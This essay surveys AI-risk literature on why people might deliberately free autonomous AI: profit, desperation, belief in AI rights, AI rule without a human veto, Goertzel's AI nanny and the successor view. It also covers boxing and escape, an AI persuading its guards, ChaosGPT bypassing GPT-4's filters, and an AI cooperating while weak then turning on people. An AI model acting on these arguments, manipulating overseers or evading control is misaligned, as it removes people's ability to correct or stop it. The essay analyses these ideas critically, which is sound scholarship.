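# Why some people would choose to build and release fully autonomous AI

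## How early writers on AI risk described voluntary release

In writing on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, voluntary release means a decision by the people who control an AI system to let it act on its own. They might do this for money, or because a competitor has already done it and is winning. The literature also describes four motives that don't depend on competition: the belief that AI would govern better than people, the view that it would make a worthy successor to humanity, the conviction that it has a right to be free, and curiosity about what would happen.

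Early writers on AI risk said very little about why people might choose to release a fully autonomous AI. They mostly worried about an AI escaping people who were trying to contain it.

### AGI, autonomy and confinement

The AI in these discussions is usually artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey of the field, uses the term for systems that would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including domains new to them. A chess program that beats people at chess but can do nothing else is "narrow" AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy keep this two-way split for simplicity, though they admit that the real boundary may be less clean.

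Autonomy is separate from generality. An autonomous AI pursues goals without a human who approves its actions or can reliably correct or stop it. A high-frequency trading program is narrow, but it trades within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each trade. An AGI that only answered questions, which writers call an "oracle AI", would be general but, at least in theory, not autonomous. Military planners have terms for the degrees in between. A robot weapon with a human "in the loop" waits for an explicit order before it fires. With a human "on the loop", the robot acts on its own while the human watches, ready to intervene. If the human has only a few seconds to intervene, as Human Rights Watch found with some missile defence systems, the supervision may give little control.

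Confinement, or "AI boxing", means keeping an AI in an environment where it cannot act on the outside world without permission. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the idea from older work in computer security and framed the problem as preventing a confined AGI from communicating without authorization.

The argument for keeping an AGI in a box is that it gives the makers time to find out what they have built. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and almost any goal fails if someone switches off the system pursuing it. So even without being hostile, an AGI with a goal its makers never intended would have reason to gather resources and protect itself, and if it were indifferent to human survival, it could do enormous damage along the way.

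Much of the early literature is about whether the box would hold. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out that a perfectly sealed box is useless, since people have to observe the AI to get anything from it, and the AI affects them through whatever they observe. An AI that understands human psychology could persuade its guards to release it. It could also become so useful that nobody is willing to reset it. Sotala and Yampolskiy report a near-consensus that such external constraints might help temporarily with less advanced AGIs but would fail against truly superintelligent ones.

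All of this assumes that the people in charge of the AI are trying to contain it. Sotala made the assumption explicit in a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, which points out that confinement depends on the AI's builders wanting to keep it confined. Stronger confinement does not stop builders who intend to release the AI, because they can let it out themselves.

Sotala notes that even if a cautious group builds an AGI and contains it perfectly, this may be of limited benefit if another group later builds one and deliberately sets it free. He and Yampolskiy had made a similar point about safety in general in their survey, writing that it is not enough for some AGIs to be safe, because a single powerful and unsafe one could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Anyone relying on confinement therefore needs every group capable of building an AGI to remain willing to confine it.

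### From one sentence to a heading of its own

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Sotala had been a researcher, first published the survey as a technical report because, at 60 pages, it was too long for a journal, although *Physica Scripta* later published it. Sotala lists the report as number 2013-2 and the article as 2015 in *Academic Papers*, his list of publications.

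In a passage on oracle AI titled "Oracles are likely to be released", Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that the owners of a question-answering AGI would be constantly tempted to turn it into one that acts. They focus mostly on competition. A trading algorithm earns more if it is faster and can draw on more kinds of knowledge, so financial firms would quickly adopt any advance towards general intelligence, leaving humans little chance to vet the decisions. Armed forces are under similar pressure. More broadly, Sotala and Yampolskiy expect autonomous systems to take over wherever the stakes are high, opponents are active and decisions have to be quick, and they think an arms race could leave people little choice about it.

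They then add a case from the economist James Miller. Someone who is dying, or on the losing side of a war, might free an AGI they know to be dangerous. If they care mainly about their own survival, a small chance that the AGI saves them is better than near-certain death. In the war case, rivals have made the person desperate, but the reasoning applies equally to a billionaire with cancer.

Sotala and Yampolskiy then write that some designers might choose to create freer AGIs for "aesthetic or moral reasons, preferring advanced minds to have more freedom". They cite no source for this and give no example, although the rest of the passage cites many sources.

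The sentence is about designers who *create* less constrained AGIs, not people who release a confined one. If the designer never confines the AI, there is no moment of release that a colleague or an inspector could prevent. The paper does not explain the word "aesthetic," but a plausible reading is that a person might find a free mind more beautiful than a captive one, without believing that the AI has rights. If so, persuading that person that the AI has no rights would not change their mind.

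The paper cites six works on the moral rights of machines in its discussion of how society might absorb AGIs, but it does not connect these works with the chance that a reader might release an AGI for moral reasons.

The survey also covers views on which AI should succeed humanity. They appear in a part on proposals to do nothing about AGI risk, under the heading "Let them kill us", with the philosopher Eric Dietrich and the AI researcher Hugo de Garis as the two examples. According to the survey, a person who ignores AGI risk completely must be confident of at least one of four things: that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that little useful work is possible yet, or that the destruction of humanity by AGIs would not matter. The successor view is included as a case of the fourth belief, so it serves to explain why someone would fail to prevent a disaster.

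But a person who thinks the replacement of humanity would be good has a reason to help bring it about, not just to let it happen. Sotala and Yampolskiy don't make this connection in either passage, so their survey describes a motive for release without naming anyone who holds it. The two people it discusses many pages earlier have a motive, but the survey doesn't mention release there.

Sotala gives the moral motive its own heading in his 2016 post. He lists three ways an AI could come to act autonomously. It could escape, its makers could release it, or it could stay confined and end up in control anyway because the people who receive its advice lack the time, ability or nerve to overrule it. He then divides voluntary release by motive into four kinds: economic benefit or competitive pressure; "aesthetic, ethical, or philosophical reasons"; confidence in the AI's safety; and desperation,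 as in Miller's case.

Competition still gets by far the most space and has the best evidence. Sotala cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 through a software glitch, as a sign that companies will trust automated systems with sums large enough to ruin them. He also argues that startups have a stronger incentive to gamble on autonomy first, because an established company has more to lose from a malfunction.

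Sotala's two-sentence entry on ethical reasons describes two kinds of people who might release an AI. Some would object to confinement on principle. Sotala observes that not everyone will agree that confining an AI is ethically acceptable, and cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who raised the question of moral rights for machines in 2012. Sotala also suggests that a designer might become attached to an AI, even knowing that it had nothing corresponding to the ability to suffer. The designer might come to see it as something like their child and feel that it deserved to act autonomously.

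The comparison with a child shows that someone could want to free an AI without believing that it can feel anything. Parents let their children leave home because they think that is what one does with children, not because of a finding about the children's nervous systems. A designer who thought about an AI in the same way could accept every sceptical claim about machine consciousness and still release it. A designer motivated only by the belief that the AI suffers would lose that reason if shown convincingly that it does not.

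These texts contain little evidence that such people exist. Gunkel appears as someone who raised a question about rights, which is very different from being willing to release an AGI. The parental designer is hypothetical. Sotala presents both only as possibilities.

By 2018 the list had grown again to five reasons for release. In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, a summary of a book chapter published that year, Sotala gives them as economic benefit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist reasons, "ethical or philosophical reasons", confidence in the AI's safety, and desperate circumstances. Sotala drops the word "aesthetic" and adds the criminal or terrorist category, which separates people who free an AI to hurt others from those who free it out of conscience.

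He also spells out a consequence of release that the earlier texts leave implicit. An AI freed by its makers doesn't have to gather resources under their supervision or on the run from them, as an escaped AI would. Its makers might even put it in charge of a large corporation from the start, to use the corporation's resources as it likes.

The belief that an AI ought to be free is the only one of the four non-competitive motives that these texts give as a reason for release. The successor view appears in the survey, but as a reason for not caring about the danger. The belief that AI would govern better than people is on none of the three lists of reasons. Sotala's entry on confidence comes closest, since he allows for a team that thinks, rightly or wrongly, that its AI shares human values, but thinking a system is harmless is a much weaker belief than thinking it should rule. Curiosity is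 also missing, unless "aesthetic" is read very broadly, and Sotala and Yampolskiy connect that word with a preference for freedom, not a wish to find out what happens.

### What the entry does in a disjunctive argument

Sotala includes this motive in a list of catastrophic risks, despite the little evidence for it, because any one of the scenarios on the list could be enough to cause a catastrophe. This is what "disjunctive" means in the titles of both the post and the chapter.

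Critics of AI risk often complain that the standard story is a chain. A research group has to build an AGI, the AGI has to become superintelligent, it has to escape, it has to avoid detection, and it has to take over the world. Each link might fail, and the probability of the whole chain is the product of the probabilities of the links (each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones held). Five links at 80% each give about 33%. The more detailed the story, the less likely it is. Sotala thinks this criticism of the single story is correct, and his answer is that there are many stories. Where any one of several routes leads to the same place, the thing to calculate is the chance that at least one of them comes off. For independent routes with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that is

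1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₙ).

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that there are five independent routes by which an AI could become autonomous, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%. If engineers made escape, one of the five routes, impossible, the total would fall to about 34%. This illustrates the post's main conclusion that ways of keeping AIs confined would not be enough, even if we knew that they worked.

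Adding a sixth route, release on moral grounds, with a probability of only 1% raises the total from 41% to about 41.5%. But if regulators stop firms from releasing AIs for profit, security engineers stop escapes, and the other routes are closed too, that 1% becomes the whole of the remaining risk, because none of those measures was aimed at moral release. A rare motive therefore matters more as the obvious dangers are dealt with.

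The routes to release are not really independent. If most of the people who would free an AI on principle work at companies that would have freed it for profit anyway, the moral route adds very little to the overall chance of release. The chance of *A* or *B* is the chance of *A* plus the chance of *B* minus the chance of both, and nobody in this literature has tried to estimate the overlap.

An AI becoming autonomous would not by itself be a catastrophe. Sotala's 2018 summary has a table with five headings: how large an advantage the AI gains, how capable it must be before it turns on people, where its capability comes from, how it becomes autonomous, and how many AIs there are. The entries under each heading are alternatives, but a scenario needs something from every heading. A reader could accept that there are a dozen ways for an AI to become autonomous and still doubt that it would then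 have the power or inclination to do much harm. The disjunctive argument implies that the step to autonomy is hard to block, but it has little bearing on the other steps.

Sotala illustrates the table with four scenarios. The AIs escape in two of them, their owners release them for economic reasons in another, and in the last an AI corporate adviser stays officially confined while it runs the company in practice. Nobody in any of the four frees an AI for ethical or philosophical reasons, although Sotala gave that motive its own heading.

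### Where later catalogues put it

Other people were compiling lists of AI catastrophes by then, and well-meant release fits awkwardly into most of them.

Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts risks by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is behind the disaster. Its table has three columns for disasters that humans cause. The error column covers mistakes by programmers and operators. The terror column covers hackers, states that build AI weapons, and members of doomsday cults. The remaining column covers people who "rationally" accept a small chance of a huge disaster for personal gain. Turchin and Denkenberger put the word in scare quotes because such people ignore how many others are making the same bet.

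Turchin and Denkenberger's table has no clear place for an engineer who frees an AGI because she thinks captivity is wrong. She acts on purpose, does not want anyone to die, and expects no profit. If the release ends badly, one could call her decision an error in a broad sense, but the error column would then include both a distracted safety driver and a considered moral judgment, which have very little in common. The table does include a researcher who runs a dangerous experiment, as a "rational" risk-taker, but his motive is fame.

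The omission matters by their own standard, because they sort by agency to show where to aim prevention, and a cause with no column has no prevention aimed at it. They call risks that earlier writers mentioned but current discussion leaves out "orphaned", and well-meant release looks like one of these.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) discusses voluntary release in a section called "Unleashing AI Agents". Its main example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that bypassed GPT-4's safety filters a month after the model's release and turned it into an agent with instructions to "destroy humanity", among other things. The agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets. The section also quotes two prominent AI scientists, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Richard Sutton, on the prospect that humans will not remain dominant, and raises the possibility that people who lose their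 livelihoods to automation will want revenge. According to the section, someone might unleash a dangerous agent because they want to hurt people, believe as a matter of ideology that technology should speed up, or think that AIs are owed the same rights and freedoms as humans.

The list now explicitly includes believers in AI rights, but in the same sentence as people who want to cause harm. Sotala had kept the two groups apart five years earlier. There is a case for combining them, since a dangerous agent is dangerous whatever its owner's motives, but they may require different remedies. One can hope to deter a malicious person with punishment, or identify him by his hostility. Someone who believes she is ending an injustice may not seem hostile at all, and may accept punishment as a consequence of doing right. ChaosGPT is good evidence that somebody will give an AI agent a monstrous goal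 within weeks of getting the chance, but it is no evidence of how many people would free one out of principle.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) has a separate class for "voluntary MPAI deployment", which is the closest thing to Sotala's entry. MPAI stands for misaligned prepotent AI, roughly an AI that humanity could not stop and whose effects humanity would not survive. The class covers cases where researchers have made alignment easy and existing systems are safe from theft, but some "misguided persons" still build and deploy a dangerous system. One cause is indifference, where people who do not care whether the human species survives pursue values that happen to lead to its extinction. At least some holders of the successor view would fit that description. Another cause is confusion, where developers who would normally never threaten human welfare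 become convinced by "morally confusing arguments", which might come from malicious or indifferent people, or from an AI.

The 2015 and 2016 texts classify an AI talking its way out of the box as an escape rather than a voluntary release. In practice, it may be very hard to tell whether the AI has manipulated or persuaded a guard, and the guard is unlikely to be much help in working out which.

"Confusion" is also a loaded name for the category, because it implies that the developer has made a mistake. That may well be true in every case the category is meant to cover, since the AI would by definition be fatal. But the developer does not know that she is deploying an MPAI. She is convinced by an argument that AIs deserve freedom, would rule more wisely, or ought to inherit the world. She would say that the people keeping AI contained are the confused ones, and nobody can answer her without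 examining her argument.

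## The belief that AI would govern better than people

The case for letting an AI rule starts from a complaint about human government that most people would accept. Politicians favour their supporters, believe what suits them and rarely plan much past the next election. An AI need not have supporters or elections. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Human governments decide badly because of bias, self-interest and short horizons.
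2. A capable enough AI would decide better.
3. If people could veto the AI's decisions, their bias, self-interest and short horizons would come back in through the veto.
4. So the AI should rule without a human veto.

The first two premises only justify using AI as a very good adviser. A finance minister could accept both, have an AI draft the budget, and still send the draft to parliament. The third premise rules this out, because it implies that parliament is part of the problem the AI is meant to correct. An AI that governs without anyone able to veto its decisions is autonomous, so anyone who accepts all three premises has a reason to release one, even if there are no rivals.

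### Machines with better consciences

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, gave an early defence of the second premise in *Ethics for Machines* (2000). He treats government as a machine that people have already built. A bureaucracy runs on rules, and many of the people in it work as sensors who recognise the facts of a case, while the law determines what happens next. Hall points out that the most murderous governments of the twentieth century were autocracies under individual humans such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and that the liberal Western democracies, which he counts as "more autonomous machines", were much less evil.

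This is a good argument for government by rules rather than by individual rulers, but a poor one for removing the human veto. In a liberal democracy, many people can block a decision, including judges, legislators and voters, whereas Stalin had got rid of nearly everyone who could stop him. If the comparison favours anything, it favours more vetoes, and an AI that ruled alone would be more like Stalin in this respect.

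Hall also argues that people have a duty to build their moral superiors. He borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose a society without knowing what place they will have in it, and adds "robotic demigods" who are wiser and kinder than any human. The chooser might turn out to be a demigod, and if not, would still live in a world that demigods were improving. Hall concludes that if we can make machines that exceed us morally, we are "bound to do so", because they would take better care of everything we value. The thought experiment assumes that the demigods are good. Hall recognizes how much depends on this, and calls it blatantly stupid to build superhuman machines without consciences.

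*The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of Hall's book *Beyond AI*, argues that machines could have better morals than people because they could avoid failings much like those in the first premise. People have short horizons partly because they die, whereas an AI might live indefinitely and could never count on dying before someone found out what it had done. People also have an instinct for rank that lets authority override conscience. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, for example, ordinary people gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a scientist told them to. Designers could leave that instinct out of an AI. People also deceive themselves, since the easiest way to lie convincingly is to believe the lie, while an AI could have much better insight into its own motives.

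Hall's best illustration of human weakness is an experiment with a coffee fund. Psychologists at Newcastle University put a picture above the price list for their department's honesty-box coffee service, using flowers in some weeks and a pair of eyes in others. They collected nearly three times as much money in the weeks with the eyes. Hall infers that human honesty switches on and off in response to crude cues that nobody consciously notices.

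Storrs-Hall is more optimistic about well-built AIs than about AIs in general. He expects corporate AIs to be aggressive and selfish and military ones to have equally disturbing motives, and he thinks it almost certain that somebody will build a superhuman psychopath. He describes the good ones as friends, guides and mentors, and does not ask for them to rule. In *Ethics for Machines*, an article with the same title as the 2000 essay, he predicts that within 50 years AIs will be the only really moral creatures and people will learn their morals from them. People could learn from AIs in this way without giving them power over people.

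Hall writes that in the long run, any vaguely utilitarian morality would favour giving properly designed AIs their freedom, because free AIs could do more good for society. This argument requires only that people be better off if they release the AI, whether or not it has any right to be free.

### The AI nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AGI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines an AI ruler about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge force of robots. It would have to work towards abolishing disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

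Goertzel came to this view "gradually and reluctantly" from five premises. He argues that nobody can practically halt technological progress, that this progress lets smaller and less capable groups do increasing damage, and that people will become less able to watch for such dangers and prevent them. He also thinks a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to start a good "singularity", a runaway period of technological change led by superhuman minds. Finally, he thinks a permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable, so the nanny should only delay it. He compares the nanny to government, which he also dislikes but thinks necessary, given what people are like.

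The nanny doesn't have to be a better moral being than its subjects, as Hall's machines do. It has to be cleverer than they are and stick to its instructions. Goertzel limits it in several ways:

- It has a strong inhibition against changing its own goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence.
- It has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.
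- It must stay open to suggestions that it has misread its goals.
- It must cede control of the world within 200 years.

Under the second limit, the AI itself predicts what people would oppose. People do not vote, and if the AI predicts wrongly they can only make suggestions. The last limit makes the nanny's role temporary. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a real nanny leaves when the children grow up, but in his sketch the nanny hands over to "a more intelligent AI", not back to people. His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that holds off the singularity for ever, so its builders could choose to leave out the time limit.

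Some critics expect the nanny to turn into a dictator. Goertzel replies that "power corrupts" is a claim about human psychology, not a law of intelligent systems. That seems right, since greed and vanity evolved in humans and a designed mind needn't share them. But an incorruptible ruler can still do terrible things if its makers wrote its goals badly, and this one strongly resists changes to its goals. Goertzel admits that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution, but he says the nanny should be judged against the alternatives rather than on whether it is safe.

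Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon think a nanny AI wouldn't be much easier to build than the superintelligence it is meant to postpone. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they argue that a safe nanny would require solutions to most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably acts for human good. This challenges Goertzel's fourth premise. He had already answered a similar complaint by pointing out that a friendly superintelligence must keep its goals while repeatedly rewriting itself, whereas the nanny barely rewrites itself. He can fairly claim to avoid that hard problem, but he still has to get the nanny's goals right the first time.

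Goertzel finds it conceivable that the most powerful governments could cooperate to install the AI nanny, or that a particular party could install it "without asking everybody else's permission". In the second case, people who think they are protecting everyone would voluntarily release an AI on a global scale.

### Yudkowsky's argument and what undid it

Eliezer Yudkowsky led the founding of MIRI, under an earlier name, in 2000 and became one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, but he started out wanting to build one as fast as possible. In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, he recalls that in 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which minds smarter than ours build even smarter minds, and knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. When somebody asked how he knew a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as denial.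 He believed that his own ethics depended on his intelligence, since you can't explain the Prisoner's Dilemma to a chimpanzee, and so superintelligence would surely bring "supermorality".

In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky reconstructs, with some pain, a more elaborate argument he held by 1997. He argued that if life has no meaning, every outcome has a value of zero, and it makes no difference what anyone does. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to discover it in thousands of years of trying, so they need a superintelligence to find it.

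In symbols (which Yudkowsky doesn't use), let *p* be the probability that life has meaning, and let *M* be the value of an outcome if it does. The case for building a superintelligence over not building one is then

*p* × [*M*(build) − *M*(don't build)] + (1 − *p*) × [0 − 0].

In this argument, only the possibility that life has meaning affects the decision, because if life has no meaning, no choice is better than another. Even if the superintelligence wiped out humanity, the argument goes, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, so nobody would have grounds to complain.

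This is the most extreme form of the third premise. On this view, a human who tries to stop the superintelligence is either mistaken about what is right or objecting when there is no right answer, so a veto could never do any good.

Yudkowsky made this reconstruction from memory, which he says he doesn't trust, and he declines to reread what he wrote then. He was certainly arguing about ethics in public in October 1997, when he began a mailing-list post, *Ethics and Morality*, by calling his own views "somewhat controversial" (Yudkowsky, 1997).

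He now finds more errors in the argument than he can count. One was thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain, with a real zero. The cancelling works just as well if every outcome is worth 100, so the zero had nothing to do with life being meaningless. A worse error was assuming that any mind that worked out what it should do would necessarily do it. He had assumed that by "right" people mean "an argument that would compel every possible mind". Without that assumption, it is also possible that the superintelligence would find nothing that compels it while people still had a great deal to lose.

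Yudkowsky stumbled on that possibility in 2000. In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he describes the small thought that perhaps some people would prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. This replaces the two zeros in the formula with what people want in that case, *H*(build) and *H*(don't build), which no longer cancel. If building the superintelligence gets everyone killed, the second half of the sum is very large and negative.

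Yudkowsky chose to take people's preferences into account, even though if nothing is right then it isn't right to respect preferences either. His reasons were practical. People whose preferences he ignored would have a motive to fight his project, and he didn't want Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute and would probably prefer not to die, to regret having helped him. So he set about designing a fallback morality to write into the AI in case it found no morality of its own. To do this he had to think for the first time about what one would put into the machine, and he credits that work, more than his reasons for starting it, with making morality less mysterious to him.

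A summary of Yudkowsky's next post, *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, adds that having a plan in case his old beliefs were false let him reconsider them slowly. By the time he wrote *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he saw benevolence as something designers have to produce.

The direct challenge in 1996 was exactly the right question, but it had no effect on him. He responded instead to a minor problem that he could treat as a repair to his theory. This is one man's account of himself, written years later to teach a lesson, so it is weak evidence about how to persuade people in general. But it does establish that a capable, well-meaning person held this view and set out to act on it. The early surveys of AI risk offered no such real example of the designers they imagined.

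### Does greater intelligence bring better morals?

The young Yudkowsky lacked an idea now called the orthogonality thesis. As the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could understand human ethics better than any human philosopher and still care only about making paperclips. It would know that people object, and would use that knowledge to stop them from interfering.

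Some people who reject much of the case for AI risk accept this part. Caplan (2016), an economist responding to a list of claims from Yudkowsky, agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of that item too full of jargon to judge. The item also denied "moral internalism", roughly the view that understanding a moral truth moves anyone who understands it to act on it. Yudkowsky had relied on this view when he was young, without noticing.

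Goertzel's *Superintelligence* (2015), a review essay named after Bostrom's book, replies that this argument relies too heavily on what is possible "in principle". Goertzel's example is that thermodynamics allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic chicken, yet nobody worries about it. Goertzel accepts that human-friendly minds are probably a small fraction of all possible minds, but argues that engineers won't pick an AI at random. They will build it, teach it and work alongside it, and later AIs will develop from that starting point.

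This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that AI will be hostile because most possible minds are, but it is less help to someone who wants to put an AI in charge. The orthogonality thesis refutes the claim that intelligence *guarantees* good morals, so anyone proposing AI rule needs evidence about the particular AI, and its makers' good intentions are rather weak evidence. Goertzel himself tends to agree that a human-level AGI with friendly goals, if left free to modify itself, would probably end up pursuing different goals.

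Hall's reasons for optimism are also weaker when the AI is a ruler. Hall notes that more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. But he thinks humans inherit a moral instinct, much as they inherit a capacity for language, so the statistic only shows the effect of intelligence on creatures that already have a conscience. He also argues that honesty is the better strategy in the long run, because cheats lose their partners. That is true among traders, but a ruler with an army of robots doesn't need partners, and nobody can punish it. Hall himself worries that very large gaps in ability could remove the pressure to return favours, and the gap between an AI that ruled the world and its subjects would be about as large as possible.

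The claim that AI would govern better also depends on what "better" means. Hall judges moral codes by whether they make societies flourish and spread. Voss, in *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, objects that Hall neither clearly defines this goal nor justifies it. This objection matters more for a government than for an essay, because two equally intelligent and honest AIs could govern very differently. One might maximise growth while the other protected people who wanted no part in it. Greater intelligence would help each AI achieve its goal, but it would give people no basis for choosing between them.

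Robert Sparrow doubts that a machine could be a moral authority. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, he follows the philosopher Raimond Gaita in arguing that a moral dilemma belongs to the particular person who faces it, and that the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. He concludes that a machine could offer only a "shallow simulacrum" of ethics. If Sparrow is right, his argument undermines Hall's hope for a machine mentor more than Goertzel's nanny, because people may not need a moral authority to run the ports or detect a home-made virus.

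### What a veto is worth

The third premise assumes that human vetoes do more harm than good. Whether they do depends on how bad the AI's rare mistakes are.

Suppose that 99% of an AI's decisions are good and do 1 unit of good each, while the other 1% do *H* units of harm each. The people with the veto are poor judges, who block a fifth of the good decisions and catch only half of the bad ones. Per decision, the veto loses 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198 units of good and prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × *H* = 0.005*H* units of harm. It therefore does more good than harm once *H* is more than about 40, so even a prejudiced and muddled parliament can be worth keeping if the AI's mistakes are that harmful. They surely are in war, or in decisions about the AI's own powers, though perhaps not in road repairs.

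A defender of AI rule could answer that people may catch none of a superintelligence's mistakes, rather than half, because they can't follow its reasoning, and that the veto would then only do harm. But if people can't tell its good decisions from its bad ones, they have lost most of their grounds for believing the second premise.

The defender could also say that vetoes fail systematically, because a legislature will block the reforms that hurt its own members. This is true, but it is a reason to give the veto to someone else, such as a court, a jury or the voters. To conclude that no human should hold a veto, one has to believe that every possible human veto is worse than none.

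The handover may also be permanent. People who keep a veto too long can still give it up later, but if they give it up to an AI that resists changes to its goals, they may never get it back. Waiting could also be fatal. Yudkowsky in 1997 feared that nanotechnological weapons would arrive before superintelligence did, and Goertzel fears small groups with cheap means of mass murder. Such dangers would justify a handover only if the chance of disaster without the AI were high and the people making the handover were fairly sure that their AI would prevent it.

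Goertzel would want to see how the nanny behaves before giving it too much power. That is sensible, but it requires a trial period in which people can still say no, so they would have to ignore the third premise for a while. Bostrom worries that a trial might prove little, because an AI could cooperate while weak and turn on people once strong. Goertzel sees no reason to think this especially likely, and suggests experiments on AIs less intelligent than humans to find out when it happens.

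### Expertise, consent and a minister called Diella

The political philosopher David Estlund would say that an AI has no right to rule just because it makes better decisions than people, even if everyone knew that it did. He calls the step from "you know better" to "you are in charge" the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know exactly what you should eat without having any authority to make you eat it. Estlund thinks power over people needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the moral experts are. They would presumably also disagree about which AI was wise.

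Somebody who cares only about results will not find this convincing. To them, it doesn't matter whether people agreed if everyone ends up healthier, richer and safer. Goertzel's metaphor suggests that agreement isn't needed, since children don't choose their nanny. But Estlund's point is that being clever doesn't entitle anyone to treat other adults as children.

The philosopher John Danaher has a related worry about "algocracy", or rule by algorithm. He argues that when people can neither follow the reasoning behind public decisions nor take part in it, the decisions lose legitimacy even if they turn out well. His objection also applies to systems that formally give humans a veto, if the officials who hold it can't understand what they are approving.

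Some people seem open to voting for AI rule. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, about half of the European respondents favoured cutting the number of members of parliament and giving their seats to an algorithm. But an algorithm with only some of the seats can be outvoted, and respondents could have said yes because they were fed up with politicians, without wanting to give up the power to overrule a machine. A survey testing support for the full argument would have to ask whether an AI's decision should stand when most people oppose it. Even the proposed AI nanny would have an inhibition against overriding a majority in this way.

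In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. He presented it as a way to keep corruption out of government contracts, which applies the first two premises to a single department. Diella had previously been a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. The decree on the new government, however, made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. An elected politician therefore controls a system meant to be free of politicians' failings, and a believer in the third premise would call that the flaw in the scheme. Whatever its title, Diella would be a ruler in the argument's sense only if Rama and his successors lost the power to overrule it.

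## Who has wanted AI to succeed humanity

Some writers on AI think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to take humanity's place. This is the successor view, and its critics call those who hold it successionists. The view differs from support for an AI nanny, which would rule for people's benefit and so would fail if they died out.

The view comes in several grades, which differ in what happens to the humans:

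1. Coexistence: AI descendants take the lead, and people live on beside them.
2. Retirement by consent: people choose to hand over the future, and then fade away on their own terms.
3. Gradual replacement: humans lose their place bit by bit, perhaps by turning into machines themselves, without anyone ever making one big decision.
4. Replacement by force: AIs get rid of people who wanted to stay, and the holder of the view accepts this.

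In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a critical essay on why the view spreads, Jan Kulveit (2025) complains that successionists often defend one claim and then rely on a much bolder one. They defend the modest claim that some form of succession may happen one day and even be desirable, but rely on the claim that the kinds of succession we will probably get if nobody prevents them are good.

It also matters whether someone predicts succession, welcomes it, or urges people to bring it about. Sotala and Yampolskiy predict something close to gradual replacement, in which AGIs make more and more of the decisions until people can hardly replace the AGIs, but they present this as a reason to worry. Another person could welcome the same forecast and still do nothing to bring it about. Only someone who thinks people ought to bring succession about has a motive for releasing an AI, and that person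 must eventually release one, because an AI that humans can still switch off hasn't succeeded them.

Some support for an AI successor is conditional. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should preserve them. But if climate change or incurable viruses pushed humanity to the brink, they think it might be useful to envision a successor that could preserve that value and pass it on. Their view gives no reason to release an AI while humanity is doing tolerably well.

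### Moravec, Minsky and the "mind children"

The favourite metaphor of people who hold the successor view comes from the title of *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of his writing is forecasting. *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (Moravec, 1994) compares the development of machines with the evolution of animals. It describes industrial machinery without computers as about as flexible as a single-celled organism, and likens the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. Moravec expected computers to become a thousand times more powerful within the decade, which should make reptile-like robots possible, and robots to learn like mammals within the next half century. In *The Age of Robots*, he notes that the best robots cost as much as a house, had about the computing power of an insect's nervous system, and mostly painted and welded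 cars.

Moravec did not want to stop the succession he predicted, though a person could accept this whole timetable and still campaign against it. In a passage that Kulveit quotes, he says he is less alarmed than many people because he regards the machines as our progeny, "ourselves in more potent form". In *Robot* (1999), he urges people to give these children every advantage, arrange a comfortable retirement for themselves, and voluntarily "bow out" when they can no longer contribute.

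A parent can retire without deciding for anyone else, but if some humans step aside for machines, the rest have to live with the machines whether they agreed or not. Hal Finney wrote in a 1997 mailing-list post, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, that Moravec had suggested AIs in space would leave the earth alone for some time, but that the resulting stability would be temporary.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, borrowed Moravec's phrase for a gentler idea in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). Much of the article is about ageing. Minsky wrote that average life expectancy had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but that the longest lives still ended at around 115. He argued that people who wanted to live longer would have to replace their worn-out parts, eventually including the brain.

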